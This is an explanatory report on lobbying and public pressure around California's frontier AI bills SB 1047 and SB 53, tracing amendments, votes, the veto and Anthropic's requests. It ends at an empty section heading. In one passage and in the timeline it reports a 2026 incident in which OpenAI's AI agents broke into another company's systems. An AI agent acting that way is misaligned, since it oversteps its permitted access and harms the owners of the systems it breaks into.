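# Inside and outside pressure on California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53

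## The two bills, the lawmaking process and the two kinds of pressure

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Both bills define these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, authored both bills, and the legislature passed them. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

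SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, went to the same governor and faced much of the same opposition, including business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association. SB 53 required less of the companies, which helps explain why the governor signed it after vetoing SB 1047. But somebody had to decide what to leave out, and many people tried to influence that decision. Companies, investors, scientists, advocacy groups, actors and members of Congress all took part at some point in the two years.

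SB 1047 set out safety duties backed by liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm caused. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised an early version as requiring developers, and the companies supplying them with computing power, to put safeguards in place against critical harms. The version that reached Newsom included third-party audits (independent checks of a developer's safety practices). It also required developers to be able to fully shut down a covered model, a requirement the press called the "kill switch".

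SB 53 mainly imposes transparency requirements, which are duties to publish or report safety practices and incidents, with penalties for failing to do so. A frontier developer (a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) largely chooses its own safety measures, but the biggest developers must publish theirs and follow them. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as the lighter of the two bills and notes that an audit provision in an earlier draft was dropped before final passage.

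The companies' positions also changed. OpenAI argued against SB 1047, saying that AI regulation was best left to the federal government, as Friedland (2024) reported for a Georgetown University research centre. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, neither OpenAI nor Google opposed SB 53, though both stressed federal preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state law.

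### Inside and outside pressure

Inside pressure is influence through private access to decision-makers, including lobbying, technical advice, negotiation over text and personal ties. Outside pressure is influence through public action, such as open letters, polls, press campaigns, endorsements and protest. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, makes nearly the same distinction between direct lobbying of policy-makers and outside lobbying, which targets public opinion. He also lists two channels that fit neither category. A group can try to affect who holds office, for instance by helping in election campaigns, and a business can have "structural power", meaning that officials take its interests into account because they care where it will invest. Structural power may matter for these bills because California is home to many of the leading AI developers.

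Inside and outside pressure are kinds of action, so one organization can use both. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did so on SB 1047. It negotiated over the bill's text in the summer of 2024 and also published its letters about the bill, so reporters and undecided legislators could read them. The same letter could be used in bargaining with Wiener's office and as a public signal that at least one frontier developer could accept an amended bill.

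### The path of a California bill

Every bill needs an author, the legislator who introduces it. Many also have a sponsor, which in Sacramento usually means an outside organisation that proposes the bill and campaigns for it (the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* also counts legislators as sponsors). In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) found that outside groups sponsored 40% of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were also more likely to pass than similar unsponsored ones, though sponsors may be good at picking bills that were likely to pass anyway. SB 53's three sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Pressure at the drafting stage is mostly inside pressure, and it can matter a great deal because the first draft determines what everyone else will argue about.

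The leaders of each house then send the bill to one or more policy committees, depending on its subject. Hearings are public, and anyone can send a letter or speak in the comment period. Committee staff also write an analysis of the bill for members. These steps give outside pressure a formal route into the process. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) took up SB 1047 in June 2024, its analysis opened with a quotation from a public letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

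Bills that cost the state money face another, much less transparent stage. An Appropriations Committee puts them on its suspense file, the list of costly bills that it passes, amends or holds after private deliberation. The threshold for "costly" is low. The California Budget & Policy Center puts it at $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, and the state Department of Justice alone expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year. In April 2025 the Senate committee moved 33 bills to the file in 24 minutes without debate, according to CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organisation covering state politics. In summer 2024 the two committees had held about a third of the 830 bills on their files. While bills are on the file, lobbyists talk to the committee's staff and members, above all the chair. CalMatters reported in October 2025 that the Senate committee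 also often stops bills at the request of the governor's administration.

Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, disputes that the process is secretive, since anyone can read the cost estimates and analyses and respond to them. Her point is fair for the documents, but they don't show outsiders who asked the chair for what. Both of Wiener's bills went onto the suspense file in both houses, and the committee released them with amendments all four times. Outsiders can compare the public text from before and after each release, but most of the conversations in between are private.

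A bill that clears Appropriations goes to the floor, where it normally needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly or 21 in the 40-member Senate. If it passes, it repeats the process in the second house. If the second house amends it, the first house must agree to the changes in a concurrence vote. Supporters and opponents can use endorsements, constituents' calls and private persuasion to try to influence these votes, though a legislator who dislikes a bill can avoid opposing it openly. CalMatters found that only 25 of the 2,403 bills that failed in the 2023–24 session were defeated by a majority of "no" votes. Fifteen Assembly members cast no vote on SB 1047 and fourteen cast none on SB 53, though some of them may just have been absent rather than avoiding a choice.

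The governor then decides whether to sign the bill, let it become law without his signature or veto it, and he has about a month to act on bills passed in the last days of a session, according to CalMatters' coverage of the 2025 signing period. Both kinds of pressure can still reach him, but nobody can change the bill's wording at this stage, so anyone who wants changes must secure them earlier. Wiener said the usual practice is to "work things out ahead of time" with the governor.

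The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, but it last did so in 1979 (CalMatters, 2024). The Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021) cites a count by state Senate researchers of 8,710 vetoes over four decades, none of them overridden. Lack of votes is seldom the reason. Of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024, 170 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that members fear retaliation, since a governor they override is likely to veto more of their own bills. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that some legislators are glad to have the governor reject a bill so that they don't have to vote against it themselves.

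SB 1047 would have been a poor candidate for a veto override even in a legislature more willing to attempt one. It finished with 30 votes in the Senate, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required two-thirds.

### How to infer influence

Dür treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. He describes three ways to look for it: tracing the steps from a group's demand, through its contacts with decision-makers, to the outcome (process-tracing); asking participants and observers who had influence; and measuring how close the outcome came to what each group wanted. Each method misses things, so he recommends combining them. For two bills with public texts and dated votes, this means making a few checks.

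The simplest test of whether pressure changed a bill is the order of events, since a demand has to come before the change it supposedly caused. SB 1047 was last amended on 22 August 2024, so a letter or poll from September cannot explain the bill's wording, though it might help explain the veto.

We can learn more from changes in the bills' text. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists ten amended versions of SB 1047, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records seven rounds of amendment for the later bill. If only one company asked for a specific change, and the clause soon changed in exactly that way and in similar words, the company probably influenced it. Attributing a change to any one group is much harder when a dozen trade associations wanted the clause removed.

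Changes of position are also evidence, but they are easy to misread because the bills changed between votes. Only one senator voted against SB 1047 in May 2024, but nine did in August, after the Assembly had amended it. The Senate vote on SB 53 shifted similarly, from 37–0 in May 2025 to 29–8 in September, after the Assembly had substantially changed that bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents among the Assembly's amendments. Some senators may have been reacting to new text rather than to new pressure, such as the industry campaign against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024.

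Participants' accounts are another source of evidence. Participants know things that no document contains, but they also have reasons to shade the story, and their memories can be wrong. Dür points out that lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their own members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign, while officials like to insist that nobody influenced them. These cautions apply here because neither side was neutral. In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office answered by pointing to the governor's signature on SB 53. The Secure AI Project's letter of support for SB 53 calls for similar caution. Its one-by-one comparison of the bill's provisions with the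 recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had set up is useful, but the project was a sponsor of the bill and needed Newsom's signature, so it had an obvious incentive to make the match look close.

Finally, a match between a demand and an outcome does not prove influence, because other explanations may also fit. In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called its underlying concerns "hypothetical". Mission Local connects the letter to the veto with the words "Newsom listened." The order of events fits this account, and the content partly does, since Newsom said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. But he could have reached that view by himself, or heard it from his staff or an investor. His other stated objection, as Friedland reports it, was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and ignored smaller ones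 in risky settings. Friedland adds that observers also pointed to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms. Because several possible causes favored a veto, the outcome alone does not show which of them was necessary.

A group can also get what it wants without lobbying. Officials may drop a proposal because they expect a fight, which leaves no lobbying to observe. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported more success in getting the policies they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are leaders' own impressions, from a very different area of policy. Still, opponents of SB 1047 may have influenced SB 53 without having to lobby on it, if its drafters left out liability because of what had happened to the earlier bill.

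It is just as easy to underestimate a group's influence. A group that loses may have prevented something worse, and a lack of evidence about private meetings doesn't show that none took place. Any study of the two campaigns is biased towards outside pressure because open letters and polls leave records, while conversations with a committee chair usually don't.

Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024 and 13.4% in 2025, so a signature needs less explaining than a veto. Vetoed bills often come back, sometimes in narrower form. Assemblymember Ash Kalra narrowed a vetoed bill on foreign labour contractors to cover only farmworkers, and Newsom signed it in 2025. SB 53 might be just another case of this. But Newsom also vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before, so reintroducing a bill didn't guarantee his signature.

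### Timeline

The legislative dates follow FastDemocracy and LegiScan. The date on which SB 53 took effect comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047. |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1. |
| 15 August 2024 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee releases SB 1047 from the suspense file with amendments. |
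| August 2024 | Eight members of Congress from California write to Newsom against SB 1047. |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, 48–16, and the Senate concurs, 30–9. |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53. |
| June 2025 | The governor's expert group publishes its final report. |
| 5 September 2025 | The Assembly adopts the last amendments to SB 53. |
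| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7, and the Senate concurs, 29–8. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| 10 August 2026 | State officials testify at a legislative hearing on the OpenAI agent incident. |

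## How SB 1047 was written and how the opposition formed, 2023 to June 2024

Wiener published an outline of his AI safety proposal in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. The outline, SB 294, was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do without the full legal text. Lawmakers sometimes use such bills to collect comments before they write the full text, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

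SB 294 would have required companies training frontier models to give the state their safety testing plans, including what they would do if a test found signs of danger. A reviewing body would have assessed the plans and carried out audits. The outline also included strong liability for foreseeable harms, identity checks on customers renting very large amounts of computing power, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It left much undecided, and the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that it didn't define a "frontier" model. The disclosure of safety plans, already part of the 2023 outline, became the core of SB 53 two years later.

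Wiener's office said it had already consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. It also mentioned experts in industry but didn't name them. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, praised the outline for requiring policies on early warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and the outline did ask for something close to that. This looks like successful inside pressure, but his comment appeared together with the outline, so he may have been describing Wiener's idea rather than his own. The connection lasted into June 2024, when METR, which began as the center's model-testing team, sent its policy director to sit beside Wiener at a hearing and answer technical questions.

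### The three sponsors

SB 1047 had three sponsors, and they wanted somewhat different things from it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In 2023 the center organised a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The center brought a policy lawyer, Nathan Calvin, and contacts among scientists. The action fund also had a professional lobbyist in Sacramento.

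Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and cared most about who controls the technology. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), put CalCompute in the headline and mentioned the safety rules afterwards. In a letter to the Senate, the group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and that this hurt smaller firms. This argument gave legislators with little interest in catastrophic risk another reason to vote for the bill.

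Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. She was 19 when she testified for the bill, telling legislators that her generation would have to live with decisions a few companies were making without its consent.

*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the bill announcement from Wiener's office, shows how much outside pressure the supporters had prepared in advance, though it does not mention who funded these groups. On the first day, the supporters had endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, and from a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense.

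### What the original bill required

The 8 April 2024 version of the bill, in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), includes two rounds of early amendments, but a law firm's summary of the February text on JD Supra describes the same main duties. The bill applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or models that could be expected to perform about as well as one of that size. Wiener's office put the cost of such a training run at over $100 million and said no existing system was that large.

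The bill's central concept was a "hazardous capability", meaning that a model could make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. The bill called these disasters critical harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
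- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. If it could, it would make a "positive safety determination" and certify this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. Otherwise, it could train the model only with safeguards in place. The division would also review companies' yearly certificates, issue guidance and accredit auditors.

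The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for damages, a shutdown or even the deletion of the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that these remedies were available only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also barred developers from stopping employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General, or from retaliating against those who did.

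Suppose a company had planned to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a development cost of $200 million excluding labour. It would first have compared the planned model with existing ones. If an existing model with a positive safety determination was at least as capable, the company could have certified its own model on that basis and started training. But frontier companies usually try to build models more capable than existing ones, so the company would probably have had to follow the longer procedure.

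The company would then have had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol describing its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division. If an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model to cause a critical harm, the company could not have started training.

If tests after training had shown that the model, once experts had adjusted it, could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company could not have certified it as safe. It could still have released the model if its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. It would have had to send the state a certificate of compliance each year and report any safety incident within 72 hours. If it had ignored these duties and a disaster followed, the civil penalty could have reached $20 million for a first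 violation and $60 million for a later one (10% and 30% of the development cost), on top of any damages.

The Judiciary Committee's staff doubted that a company could tell when it had done enough to comply. They wrote that the bill's language was arguably too vague and that many of its standards used the word "reasonable." The bill also required developers to follow "industry best practices," though the field had settled on few, if any. Wiener replied that nobody could yet specify all the right guidance in detail, and he promised to keep working on the wording.

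### Why the Senate passed it 32–1

No senator voted against SB 1047 in committee, where it passed 9–0 in Judiciary, 11–0 in Governmental Organization and 5–0 in Appropriations (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024). The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, with seven senators not voting. Economic Security California Action (2024) called this broad bipartisan support. That may overstate it, because both Republicans on the Appropriations Committee had declined to vote five days earlier (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024).

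One explanation for the easy passage is that most of the industry had not yet organised, and the public record partly supports this. When the Judiciary Committee took up the bill in April, its analysis listed 41 supporters, including the sponsors, and nine opponents. All nine opponents were business or trade associations, with no frontier developer, investor or startup among them. The small AI companies on record, such as Elicit and Imbue, supported the bill, as did two venture firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist only that spring.

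Trade associations opposed the bill early. POLITICO's analysis of the bill as introduced mentions opposition from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association. *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, appeared on 20 February. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Judiciary Committee on 11 March that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Large companies often leave this kind of work to their associations, so their absence from the list of opponents is weak evidence that they weren't paying attention. In June, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin remarked that the bill was all legislators had been hearing about for six months.

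The Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June also suggests that better organised opponents would not have stopped the bill in the spring. Representatives of 11 business associations attended to oppose it, though two of the associations would drop their opposition if it was amended. The committee still passed it 8–0, and Open States again recorded no vote either way from the Republicans. The first vote against the bill in any committee came on 2 July.

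A second explanation is that senators risked little by voting yes, because the bill still had to pass the Assembly and return to the Senate, and Wiener had promised further changes. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously after reading its own staff's criticisms, probably because members expected someone to fix the wording later. The governor hadn't given senators a clear warning either; his answer about the bill in May was equivocal. Investors and startups joined the opposition late, which probably helped the margin, but I think the low stakes of an early vote mattered more.

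### The opposition before the investors' campaign

Early opponents mainly argued that the federal government should be the one to regulate AI safety. The California Chamber of Commerce agreed that safe AI development mattered but said the federal government was already addressing it (CalChamber, 2024). A coalition of associations told the Judiciary Committee that a federal agency was writing testing guidelines for large models and that California's rules could conflict with them.

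Wiener answered that Congress was close to paralysed on technology and had passed almost nothing significant since the 1990s. He also pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made to the White House in 2023. CalMatters reported that he described the bill as putting such testing commitments into law. This is a good reply to the claim that safety testing was impossible, but a weaker one to the objection to liability, because a company can reasonably promise safety tests and still not want a court to judge how well it ran them.

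The coalition also wrongly claimed that the bill would stop anyone from training a frontier model, because developers had to prove a model safe before training it but could not prove that without training it. The committee's staff checked this claim against the bill's text and rejected it. The bill only required a developer to decide whether it could make the safety determination. A developer that could not make it was still allowed to train the model with safeguards.

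Some groups bargained over the bill rather than trying to defeat it. At the June hearing, a lobbyist for California Life Sciences thanked Wiener's staff for discussing an exemption for its industry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Others pushed for a stricter law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had asked for independent audits, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making them mandatory from 2028. The institute may have influenced that proposal, but the Senate committee's staff had also suggested audits.

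### Investors, startups and open-source developers

Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains early-stage startups, also opposed the bill. Y Combinator organised a letter from startups, and Government Technology named it alongside Google and Meta among the bill's prominent opponents. This was mostly outside pressure, and it made the opposition look more like founders of small companies, who are more sympathetic opponents of regulation than Google is.

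Supporters thought the campaign was dishonest. Wiener complained of "scare tactics online" at the June hearing, and Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* later argued that the industry wanted to avoid liability and often attacked versions of the bill that did not exist. The article's opening offers no direct evidence for the claim about motive, but the claim about nonexistent versions can be checked against the bill's text.

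SB 1047 required developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, so a developer who knowingly lied in them could have gone to prison. One who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed perjury. The bill also had a provision for good-faith errors. A company that wrongly certified a model before training would have stayed in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. After those 30 days, it could still have faced a civil case. The bill did not threaten engineers with prison for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their model, but the word "perjury" in a technical bill made that fear easy to spread.

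Critics also said the bill would end open models, which developers let anyone download and modify. They had a better case here. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and modified versions on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and it did not say that this person had to be the developer. On a broad reading, a developer would have needed to switch off copies that strangers had downloaded, which is impossible. The developer also had to take reasonable steps to stop people from turning its model into a dangerous one, and users of an open model can often remove its safeguards.

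None of this applied to models below the threshold, which at the time included every existing open model. A larger model with a positive safety determination would also have been exempt from the shutdown duty. The conflict was over very powerful open models that their developers could not show to be safe. A supporter could reasonably argue that nobody should release those irreversibly, but the critics were right that the bill restricted open release. Wiener's side replied that the bill set up an advisory body to support open-source development, but that didn't settle what "full shutdown" meant. By June Wiener had accepted amendments on this point, and CalChamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, conceded that they clarified the shutdown duty's scope. She still objected that developers would be liable for what others did with their models.

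**Burdens on startups.** Wiener said repeatedly that startups would have no new duties, which was true for nearly all of them. The bill excluded companies that only built applications on someone else's model, and its main duties did not apply to modified versions of existing models. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June hearing, records the opposition's small-business witness, from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, acknowledging that the bill would not cover his model. He worried that if the state could shut down a large model because some people misused it, companies that had built products on it would suffer too, and investors might stay away.

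That could have happened, since a full shutdown covered modified copies. But a court could order one only after harm or an imminent threat, so a typical startup's risk was probably small. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action and had founded an AI startup, argued that legislation would protect responsible companies from competitors willing to cut corners.

The April text had one real problem for startups, which was its definition of a covered model. A model could qualify by performing as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a company might have reached that level a few years later for a small fraction of $100 million and had the same duties as OpenAI. By the June hearing, Wiener had limited the bill to models costing at least $100 million to train, a threshold that would rise with inflation. CalChamber remained opposed,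 partly because the latest amendments let the Frontier Model Division, starting in 2027, change the definition of a covered model.

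## The 2024 amendments and which companies they won over

The Assembly amended SB 1047 five times between 5 June and 22 August 2024. In June, Wiener limited the bill to expensive models and narrowed the shutdown duty, but the Assembly privacy committee added mandatory audits and deleted the "limited duty exemption", which had let developers skip most duties for a model they could show to be safe. The committee also recommended wider protection for whistleblowers, shortly after employees of AI companies had published a letter on the subject, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

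The August amendments mostly loosened the bill's requirements. Wiener accepted them when the Appropriations Committee released the bill from the suspense file on 15 August. About three weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a long list of changes it wanted.

### What changed in the text

By June, the bill covered a model only if training it cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. The new cost threshold removed the main risk to startups in the April text. It isn't clear who first proposed the $100 million figure, but Wiener's office had already used it to describe a covered training run, so the change mostly added that description to the bill.

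In exchange, the bill became less able to keep up with technical progress. From 2027 regulators could change the computing threshold, but not the dollar figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that if a training run of 10^26 operations ever cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous, only a new law could cover them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition of business groups sent to Assembly members in late August, used this gap against the bill and complained that developers of cheaper and more efficient models could continue unchecked.

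Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Under the June text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer, with all the duties of one, only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for training a covered model from scratch. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible.

The privacy committee's staff doubted that this was workable. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures they cited, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small chunks of text). OpenAI had also said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, someone could alter a model with one 65-millionth of the original amount of data, but would have become responsible for the result only after using almost a third of the original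 computing power.

In August Wiener added a second threshold, set at $10 million in computing costs, that no agency could change. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. Nathan Calvin, the policy lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, presented this as protection for open-source developers (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). It protected people who modify open models but did much less for a company that releases them, such as Meta, because the original developer was still responsible for modifications below that threshold, if anyone was.

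Another August amendment limited the original developer's liability to harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin read this to mean that the developer would not be liable if someone turned an open model into a cyberattack tool they could just as easily have built from scratch. The developer might be liable if the model had given the attacker a real head start.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. The April definition of a full shutdown arguably extended to copies on other people's computers. The June definition covered the training run, the model itself and only those modified versions that the developer controlled, as open-source developers had wanted. Nobody would have had a duty to be able to stop copies of an openly released model, which are the hardest to recall, but this mattered little in practice because no developer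 could have stopped them anyway. In August Wiener also removed full shutdown and deletion from the remedies the bill listed for courts to order.

In June the privacy committee moved the planned Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board, and in August Wiener removed the division. The agency took over three of the division's jobs: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The board stayed and grew to nine members.

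Anthropic wanted the division removed because a body with no experience building frontier models would have set standards for a young field. Calvin mentioned worries about overhead. The Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their costs, may have had its own reasons to avoid creating an office, though the June text let the division fund itself by charging companies fees.

The amendments removed the specialised state regulator but gave supporters stronger rules on auditing and disclosure. The rules for auditors would have been binding, whereas the regulator could only have given them guidance. Developers would also have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state.

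The amendments dropped the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers would instead send the Attorney General "statements of compliance," and lying in them would still be illegal under existing law on false documents. This was probably the smallest concession in the package, since honest mistakes had never been perjury, but opponents could no longer say that the bill threatened engineers with a new crime.

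The June text required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The August amendments changed the standard to "reasonable care", which concerns how the developer behaved rather than how confident it can be about the outcome.

Suppose a company tested a model with the best available methods and found nothing, but the model later helped someone make a biological weapon. Under the first standard, a court might have decided that the company's protocol had never provided real assurance. Under the second, reasonable care, it would ask whether a reasonable developer would have taken the same precautions. Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in tort law, the part of the law that deals with compensation for harm. Adopting it made the bill easier to defend, but also meant the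 bill added less to what courts could already do. The main addition was a list of factors for judging a developer's care, including the quality of its safety protocol.

The largest concession limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. In July, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue companies for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. After the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

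If the company in the earlier example, with development costs of $200 million, had skipped the tests in its own protocol, it would have risked a penalty of up to $20 million under the old text. The amendments removed that penalty unless the model then caused harm or was about to. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. California courts grant injunctions against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which Calvin himself described as a high bar.

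Tech Policy Press (2024) attributes the August amendments to "industry engagement", which is accurate but vague, because the companies wanted different things. Anthropic's written requests allow a more precise account.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 in July, but it liked the basic idea. It already had a policy of testing each new model for dangerous capabilities and tightening its safeguards when it found them. It had applied that policy to two product launches and considered the burden reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million on training. It objected that the bill let the state decide too early what a good safety plan looked like. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

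Anthropic proposed a deterrence model instead. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but would choose its contents. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener made all of its changes, and said that it "may or may not" do so if he made only some.

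| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | After the 15 August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Count the quality of the safety protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for AI models and cloud computing | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted safety protocol instead of filing it with the division | Adopted, with full access for the Attorney General |
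| Relax the demand for detailed test plans before training | Largely adopted: developers record specific tests before release |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted |
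| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted: lighter duties for contractors |
| Limit employees' whistleblower protections to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Not adopted |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted |

The compromise on fine-tuning mattered only for the most expensive models. For a model that cost $100 million, 10% is $10 million, so both rules give the same threshold. For a model that cost $500 million, Anthropic's rule would have set the threshold at $50 million instead of $10 million.

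Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that lied about its safety protocol, even if no one was harmed. The amended bill, at least in Calvin's summary, allowed no civil penalty in that case. So Wiener conceded more to developers on penalties than Anthropic had requested, but less on injunctions, which the Attorney General could still use to enforce the whole bill.

Wiener told the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited "Anthropic and others". The order of events is consistent with Anthropic's influence. The best textual evidence is the clause on reasonable care, since Anthropic had asked for the quality of the protocol to count and the new text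 included almost exactly that. The $10 million figure also closely matches Anthropic's request.

The evidence is weaker for perjury and the Frontier Model Division, which many opponents had attacked. Calvin says both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rules. Removing those rules probably mattered most to Economic Security California Action, given its concern about the big cloud companies.

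Anthropic's first letter was mainly inside pressure, a detailed proposal to the chair who would decide the bill's fate, with a copy to the bill's author. Its second letter went to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and now believed that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

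Anthropic named three benefits of SB 1047. The bill would require every frontier developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, which some had avoided. It would also make developers' liability depend partly on how good their protocols were, and give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. But Anthropic worried that auditors would check compliance with vague language about reasonable care, and that a careless state agency could turn the audits into a new way to enforce the law before any harm occurred.

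Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill, so this was not an endorsement. It was still useful to Wiener, because opponents had been saying that companies couldn't comply, and a frontier developer was now calling the burden "feasible" for companies like itself. Anthropic also criticised the bill's supporters, who it thought had ignored the side effects of their proposal "until very late in the process". It was harsher still a year later, when it endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, though in August 2024 it had praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety protocols to the companies.

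### The companies that did not move

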